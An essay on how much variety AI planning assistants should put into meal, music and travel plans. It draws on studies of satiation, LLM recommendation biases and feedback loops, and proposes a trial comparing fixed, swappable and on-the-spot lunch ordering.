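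Assistants have to plan further ahead for travel than for music. Spotify's AI DJ, an example in *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), selects what to play next, so it need not choose a whole evening's music in advance. An itinerary commits the user for days. *TripTailor* (2025) compared language models' itineraries with real human plans on a scale where 4 means good. The o1-mini itineraries averaged 3.68, with personalisation among their weak points, and the human plans averaged 4.19. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores are out of date.

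Developers often make variety a goal. The instructions for *MetaPlate* (2026), a meal assistant for preventing high blood sugar, list "nutritional balance and variety" third among four aims, even though each request is for a single meal. *LAPPI* (2025) asks a language model for five recipe ideas and a short explanation that highlights their balance, variety or other key factors. *TripScore* (2025) has a model score itineraries from 1 to 5 for diversity, with 5 for little or no repetition. The scale is more lenient where a destination mainly offers one type of attraction, but it has no penalty for too much variety. A trip with four art museums in a row gets a low score even if the user would love it.

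Other tests don't measure enjoyment. *ShanLiangRen* (2026) tested a meal-planning agent on 300 cases, and a nutritionist checked every plan. The five measures covered the user's constraints, nutrients, completeness and speed. A plan could score well on all five and still serve a different dinner every night to someone who wanted the same one.

Sellers also have an interest in how varied a plan is. Read and Loewenstein advised less popular brands to stress satiation and the pleasures of diversity, and to advertise where people buy in bulk. Instacart's assistant, Clementine, might suit that strategy, because the company reports that orders placed with it contain more items than its typical basket (perhaps because customers use it for bigger shops). Instacart began testing advertisements in Clementine in December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine*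 (2026). A user who sees an unfamiliar yoghurt in next week's plan may then reasonably wonder whether it was included for their benefit or an advertiser's.

### Do language models plan too much variety or too little?

The closest thing to a direct test is *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), which compared people's own choices with those a language model made for them. In the study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 each, and GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalised one had a 20-line summary drawn from their ChatGPT history.

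The researchers measured variety in two ways. The first was how evenly the picks were spread over categories such as comedy and drama. By this measure, the generic agent's lists were about a quarter of a standard deviation more varied than people's own, and the personalised agent's were about as varied as people's. The second was how much the items' descriptions differed. The generic lists were again more varied than people's, but the personalised lists were slightly less varied. In a companion study with 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o chose between pages the users already followed. Here both kinds of agent narrowed the spread of topics, the personalised one more so.

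Whether the agent chose items all at once or one at a time had a larger effect. When the generic agent switched to picking one at a time, its spread over categories fell from a quarter of a standard deviation above people's to about 0.7 below. An agent that saw a person's picks and added to them one at a time ended up nearly 1.4 below. The direction matches Simonson's gap between choosing in advance and choosing at the moment, but satiation can't be the reason, since the agent consumed nothing. Choice bracketing seems a better analogy, because a model that writes a whole list at once may balance it, while one that picks a single item chooses the closest match each time.

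Matz and colleagues measured how far personalised agents depart from people's lists, not how much people would enjoy the result. The people in the experiment, like the agents, chose their lists in advance, and nobody then watched the films. If people put more variety in such lists than they later want, a narrower list might suit them better, so the experiment doesn't establish that personalised agents plan too little variety.

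They also found, more worryingly for a planner, that people who chose unusually varied lists were mostly no more likely to get varied lists from their agents. The main exception was an agent that saw the person's own choices of the same kind, especially when it picked everything at once. Tom, who likes change, and Maya, who doesn't need it, could therefore get about the same amount of variety from an assistant that is meant to know both their preferences.

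Evidence from recipes also suggests that the amount of variety depends on how the system is set up. In *Translating Dietary Standards into Healthy Meals with Minimal Substitutions* (2026), GPT-4o produced more diverse meals than a specialised system, but only 11.9% of them had the recommended balance of fat, protein and carbohydrate, compared with 18.9% for the specialised system. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) increased the diversity of 1,000 recipes by having a model list 100 concepts first and then write ten recipes for each. Both studies measured diversity across large collections of recipes, so they provide little evidence about variety within one person's week. Still, if changing the prompt can change variety this easily, a designer needs some basis for choosing how much variety to offer.

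### A week of dinners

Suppose an assistant plans seven dinners for Maya from three dishes. Her base liking is 10 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. Her liking for a dish is 3 points lower the day after she eats it and returns to its base level by the day after that.

| Plan | Total if she eats one a day | Total if she eats one a week |
|---|---|---|
| A every time | 52 | 70 |
| A and B in turn | 64 | 64 |
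| A, B and C in turn | 60 | 60 |

On the daily schedule, alternating gives Maya four dinners worth 10 and three worth 8. Adding C makes the week worse, because A has already recovered after one day off and gains nothing from a second. On the weekly schedule, A is worth 10 every time, so each B or C lowers the total. The right amount of variety depends on the consumption interval, even though Maya's tastes are the same in both columns. If the assistant doesn't know the interval, it would be better to ask her, but alternating is the safest of the three plans because it is never more than 6 points short of the best one.

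The speed of recovery matters just as much. If the 3-point penalty lasted two days instead of one, the daily totals would be 52 for choosing A every time, 49 for alternating and 60 for rotating all three, which would move rotating from second place to first.

The size of the penalty matters less. With recovery after two days, alternating is the best daily plan for any penalty above 1 point, so a rough estimate is usually enough. Planning ahead helps when the penalty is between 1 and 2 points. At 1.5 points, A is worth 8.5 on the second night, which is still more than B, so someone who picks the more appealing dish each night always has A and gets 61 points. The alternating plan gets 64 because each B lets A recover for the following night.

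### From a record of choices to a plan

With a real user, the assistant has to estimate all of these numbers and cope with being wrong. A reasonable procedure would be to:

1. estimate base liking and recovery separately;
2. record whether the user made each past choice in advance or at the moment;
3. forecast each occasion with its date;
4. hedge only where taste is uncertain;
5. delay commitment where delay is cheap;
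6. allow swaps and learn from them;
7. ask about standing goals.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure in an assistant that plans ahead. Its support comes from experiments on people, purchase records and mathematical models, so applying any step to an assistant is an inference, and some steps go further beyond the evidence than others.

If the assistant estimates liking and recovery separately, it can move from a daily schedule to a weekly one without starting again. The field test with comics supports this step, since ratings depended on what people had just read. The easiest method is to ask "How much do you like this?" and "How soon would you happily have it again?", then correct the answers with an occasional rating after a meal. The ratings matter because the second question requires people to forecast their own satiation, which they often get wrong.

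Recommenders built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can also get this step wrong. Han and colleagues show that they can rely too heavily on recent history, and that they can give too much weight to a few past events when moods and other causes of choice aren't recorded. A dinner planner with the first fault would suggest A the day after Maya had it, when she wants it least.

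Recording when the user made a choice costs almost nothing, because the assistant only has to store the time of the choice alongside the date of the meal. The snack experiments give good reason to do so. It is less clear how best to use the record. One possibility is to add a term to the satiation model:

vₖ(t) = bₖ − λₖsₖ(t) + δDₖ

Here Dₖ is 1 if the user chose item k in advance and it differs from the item before it in the same order, and 0 otherwise. δ accounts for the extra variety in advance orders. The assistant would leave δ out when it plans, unless the user wants variety for its own sake. This approach needs both advance choices and choices made at the time of consumption from the same person, so it wouldn't work for someone who shops only on Saturdays and therefore makes only advance choices.

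Dated forecasts are meant to counter time contraction. Read and Loewenstein suggested that sellers of popular products encourage people to think about what they will want on each occasion before buying. An assistant could do this by putting the interval in the question: "You'll have had A a week earlier. Would you like it again?" The experiments on contrasting days with weeks support this fairly well for imaginary choices but only weakly for real ones. Seven such questions are also more tiresome than one, so the assistant should probably calculate most of the forecasts itself and show the user the result. It should use the satiation model for this, because asking a language model to pick dinners one date at a time might remove too much variety, as picking one at a time did in the experiment by Matz and colleagues.

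Hedging makes sense when the assistant doesn't know what the user will want. If the user's moods change, the assistant can use the value of a mixed stock to decide how much variety to buy. For an unfamiliar dish, a single early trial is usually enough. Suppose Maya has never tried D, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to value it at 12 or 4. On the weekly schedule, trying it once loses 2 points on average compared with A. But half the time she will like it better than A and gain 2 points at every later dinner. With seven dinners to plan, trying D first gives an expected total of 74, compared with 70 for A alone. With only two dinners left after the trial, she would break even on average, and with fewer, the trial would lower her expected total.

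That calculation assumes that one dinner reveals how much she likes D. A badly cooked one could lead the assistant to drop a dish she would have loved, so a second try is worth considering if the first result was surprising. The more common failure may be hedging out of habit, by spreading the orders over five dishes when it has been clear for months which one she prefers.

How long an assistant should delay a decision depends on how much harm the delay would do. A music queue can wait until the current song ends. Groceries have to arrive before dinner, but the assistant can buy a week's food and leave the order of the meals open, except that the fish should be used first. On a trip, it might book the hotel and leave some afternoons free. The playlist experiment supports waiting, at least when there are breaks between pieces. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) cites user surveys on a travel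 assistant in which people particularly liked itineraries that adapted to them.

Delaying decisions can also defeat the purpose of having an assistant. In a survey for Instacart, more than 80% of Americans said working out what to make for dinner causes them stress. If the assistant delays by asking users every evening what they want, it gives them back the job they wanted to get rid of. It could instead decide late by itself, using that day's information, and ask only when two options are close.

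Swaps are the most informative data an assistant will get in normal use, since each one is a choice made in the moment between two known items. In the snack and grocery experiments, many people wanted to change their plans when the time came. People ran those services, but the principle carries over easily to an assistant. Allowing swaps requires spare food or a later deadline for the shop.

The assistant learns less from a plan Maya leaves unchanged. If the bother of swapping a meal is equivalent to losing 1 point, she will replace B with A on the weekly schedule, where the gap is 2, but she will keep a dish that is only half a point worse than A. So when she keeps a meal, the assistant can conclude only that no other available dish was more than a point better.

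Language models may also be bad at learning from swaps. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that in bandit tasks, language models turned small, accidental early differences into stable preferences that new evidence did little to change. An assistant that once noted "enjoys variety" might keep planning variety even after the user has swapped back to A ten times. Keeping the estimates in a separate statistical model, which every swap updates by the same rule, should help. The language model could then handle only the conversation.

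The procedure should include the user's standing goals because a plan that maximises enjoyment per meal can miss something the user cares about. Read and Loewenstein note that nutritionists recommend a varied diet and that good exercise mixes different kinds of activity. They suggest that planning many meals or workouts together could help people achieve such a mix, but leave open whether people would stick to the plan. Clementine already lets customers set dietary choices once, such as gluten-free or vegetarian. A setting for "at least four different dinners a week" would be a small addition, and a better source of variety than a line in the developer's prompt. People may state goals they think they ought to have, or drop a goal without telling the assistant, so the assistant should check from time to time whether they still want those goals.

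### Choosing for someone else

Read and Loewenstein end their paper with the example of a party host who bought several kinds of premium beer. Her guests quickly finished one brand, which was her own favourite, and left plenty of the others, so she would have done better to buy only that brand. The researchers think she expected her guests to want more variety than they did, the same mistake people make when they buy for themselves.

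The anecdote about the host is only one case, and it mixes two reasons for variety. Each guest may want variety, but a group can also have different tastes even if each member wants the same thing every time. If 16 of 20 guests like A best and four like B best, the host should buy about four times as much A as B, rather than only A or equal amounts of five brands.

In experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2006), people chose more variety for others than for themselves, especially when they were accountable for the choice. Participants also expected others to tire of repeated consumption faster than they would themselves. *Study* (2006), a news report on the experiments, gives the example of eating the same snack five days in a row. The researchers' explanation in the report is that people think about the snacks and forget everything else the other person will be doing between them. This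 looks like time contraction when planning for someone else.

An assistant always chooses for someone else. No one seems to have tested whether language models overestimate how quickly users tire of things, but the people who write the models' instructions are in the position of Choi and colleagues' participants. A developer who asks for five recipes and an explanation that highlights their variety is choosing for strangers and has to justify the result. Planning the same soup five times is hard to present as good service, even when it would serve the user well.

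When a parent asks for a week of school lunches, the assistant learns the parent's forecast of how soon the child will tire of cheese sandwiches. The food left uneaten in the lunchbox is better evidence of the child's preferences. In a shared household, separate profiles let the assistant plan for the mixture of tastes instead of treating the family as one person who loves variety.

### Does ordering from an AI change what people ask for?

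People may also choose differently because they are dealing with a machine. *Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Zhang, Yang and Zhang, 2022) reports three experiments in which people imagined shopping with help from either a service robot or a member of staff. In the first, with 133 students, 62% of the robot group chose a bag of chocolates in five colours over a bag in one colour. In the second, 107 students chose seven yoghurts from seven flavours, and the robot group picked 4.22 different flavours on average, compared with 3.37 in the staff group.

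The robot group in the yoghurt experiment also reported more uncertainty about the service, but that uncertainty statistically accounted for only about a third of the difference in flavours. Zhang and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes people feel less in control, and that choosing variety helps restore their sense of control. In the third experiment, 389 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they preferred nine brands of crisps to three. When they imagined eating alone, the average was 4.28 with the robot and 3.39 with staff. The effect disappeared when the crisps were for a friend's birthday, with averages of 3.45 and 3.58. The researchers attribute this to people thinking harder about a more important purchase.

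The evidence is fairly weak. The chocolate result falls short of the usual two-sided threshold for significance (a chi-squared of 3.40 against 3.84), and it comes from comparing the robot group with an even split instead of with the staff group. Seven yoghurts picked at random would include about 4.6 flavours on average, so the robot group may just have chosen more carelessly. All the shopping was imaginary. People have also become much more familiar with AI since 2022, which could shrink any effect that depends on uncertainty.

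The robots also only took orders, so the study doesn't show how much variety people want from an assistant that plans for them. If the effect is real, it matters mainly for what an assistant learns. A new user's first few orders might be more varied than their later ones, so the assistant should give those early orders less weight.

### When plans become training data

A more lasting problem is that the assistant's plans enter the record it learns from. Suppose it alternates A and B for Maya's weekly dinner, and she changes only a quarter of the B dinners to A because swapping is a bother. The record then shows A at 62.5% of dinners, which under the logit rule implies a preference of 0.5 points instead of 2. If she never swaps, it implies no preference at all. The assistant would take this as support for alternating, and every month of accepted plans would add to that evidence.

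Systems that put a user's history into a language model's prompt can make this error. *EchoTrace* (2026) points out that items the model generated earlier can get mixed in with those the user consumed. It tracks how often a generated item gets more weight than anything else in the user's history when the model makes its next recommendation.

It is less clear whether such loops make consumption narrower or more varied. Han and colleagues predict narrowing. When users follow AI suggestions and platforms retrain on the results, recommendations can concentrate on fewer items, and niche ones can disappear first. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase data and found that the loop made each individual's purchases more diverse but made purchases across all users less diverse, with demand concentrating on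 a few popular items. Similarly, the assistant might introduce Maya to more dishes than she would have picked, but they might be the same dishes that everyone else is getting.

These results come from theory and simulated users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls simulation the main way to study long-term feedback when online experiments are not feasible. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), many earlier models left out important features of real platforms, such as regular retraining and learning from behaviour instead of ratings. None of this work shows how strong the loop is for meal plans.

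The remedy is the same in either direction, however. For each item, the assistant should record whether the user asked for it, swapped to it or accepted it, and should learn taste mainly from the first two. In the example, all of Maya's swaps go from B to A, which clearly suggests that she prefers A, even though the overall shares don't. For users who rarely swap, the assistant could leave one dinner a month unplanned and let them choose from the full menu. This takes a little effort but keeps some of their own choices in the data. It fails if the user just picks the first dish on the screen, so the menu order should be random.

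### A trial of three ways to plan

A company that delivers office lunches could test much of this directly. Each volunteer would spend three weeks under each of three arrangements, in random order, with the same eight dishes available throughout. Under the fixed plan, the assistant drafts the week's lunches on Sunday, the volunteer approves them, and nothing changes afterwards. The swappable plan is the same, except that the volunteer can change a lunch until eleven o'clock that morning. Under choice at the moment, there is no plan, and the volunteer orders each day's lunch by eleven.

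Volunteers would rate each lunch from 0 to 10 straight after eating it, and rate each three-week period as a whole when it ended, since people may enjoy one arrangement more but remember another more fondly. Waste should include prepared lunches that nobody ate as well as food left on plates, because the kitchen has to make spare lunches to allow swaps. To measure effort, the app could record the minutes volunteers spend ordering, and volunteers could report each week how much of a nuisance it was.

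The trial would need about 116 people if the difference between a person's average ratings under two arrangements has a standard deviation of 1 point across volunteers. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points in any one of the three comparisons, after correcting for making three of them. By comparison, alternating two dinners beat rotating three by nearly 0.6 points a day in Maya's week. A second group of the same size could get lunch only on Mondays and Thursdays, over a longer period. If the assistant accounts properly for the time between lunches, it should plan less variety for that group, and their swaps should not be mostly for their favourites.

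People swap on days when their mood is unusual, so ratings alone would not show whether swaps make them happier. With the volunteers' consent, the kitchen could refuse a random one in ten swap requests and send the planned lunch. Comparing ratings for granted and refused requests would show how much swaps improve ratings, although some of the difference would come from annoyance at the refusal.

If people enjoyed their meals as much with swappable plans as when choosing on the spot, and with much less effort, swappable plans would be a good default for meals. If fixed plans did equally well, the spare lunches kept for swaps would waste food. The answer could easily differ for music, where a swap wastes nothing, and for travel, where a swap can mean losing the price of a ticket.
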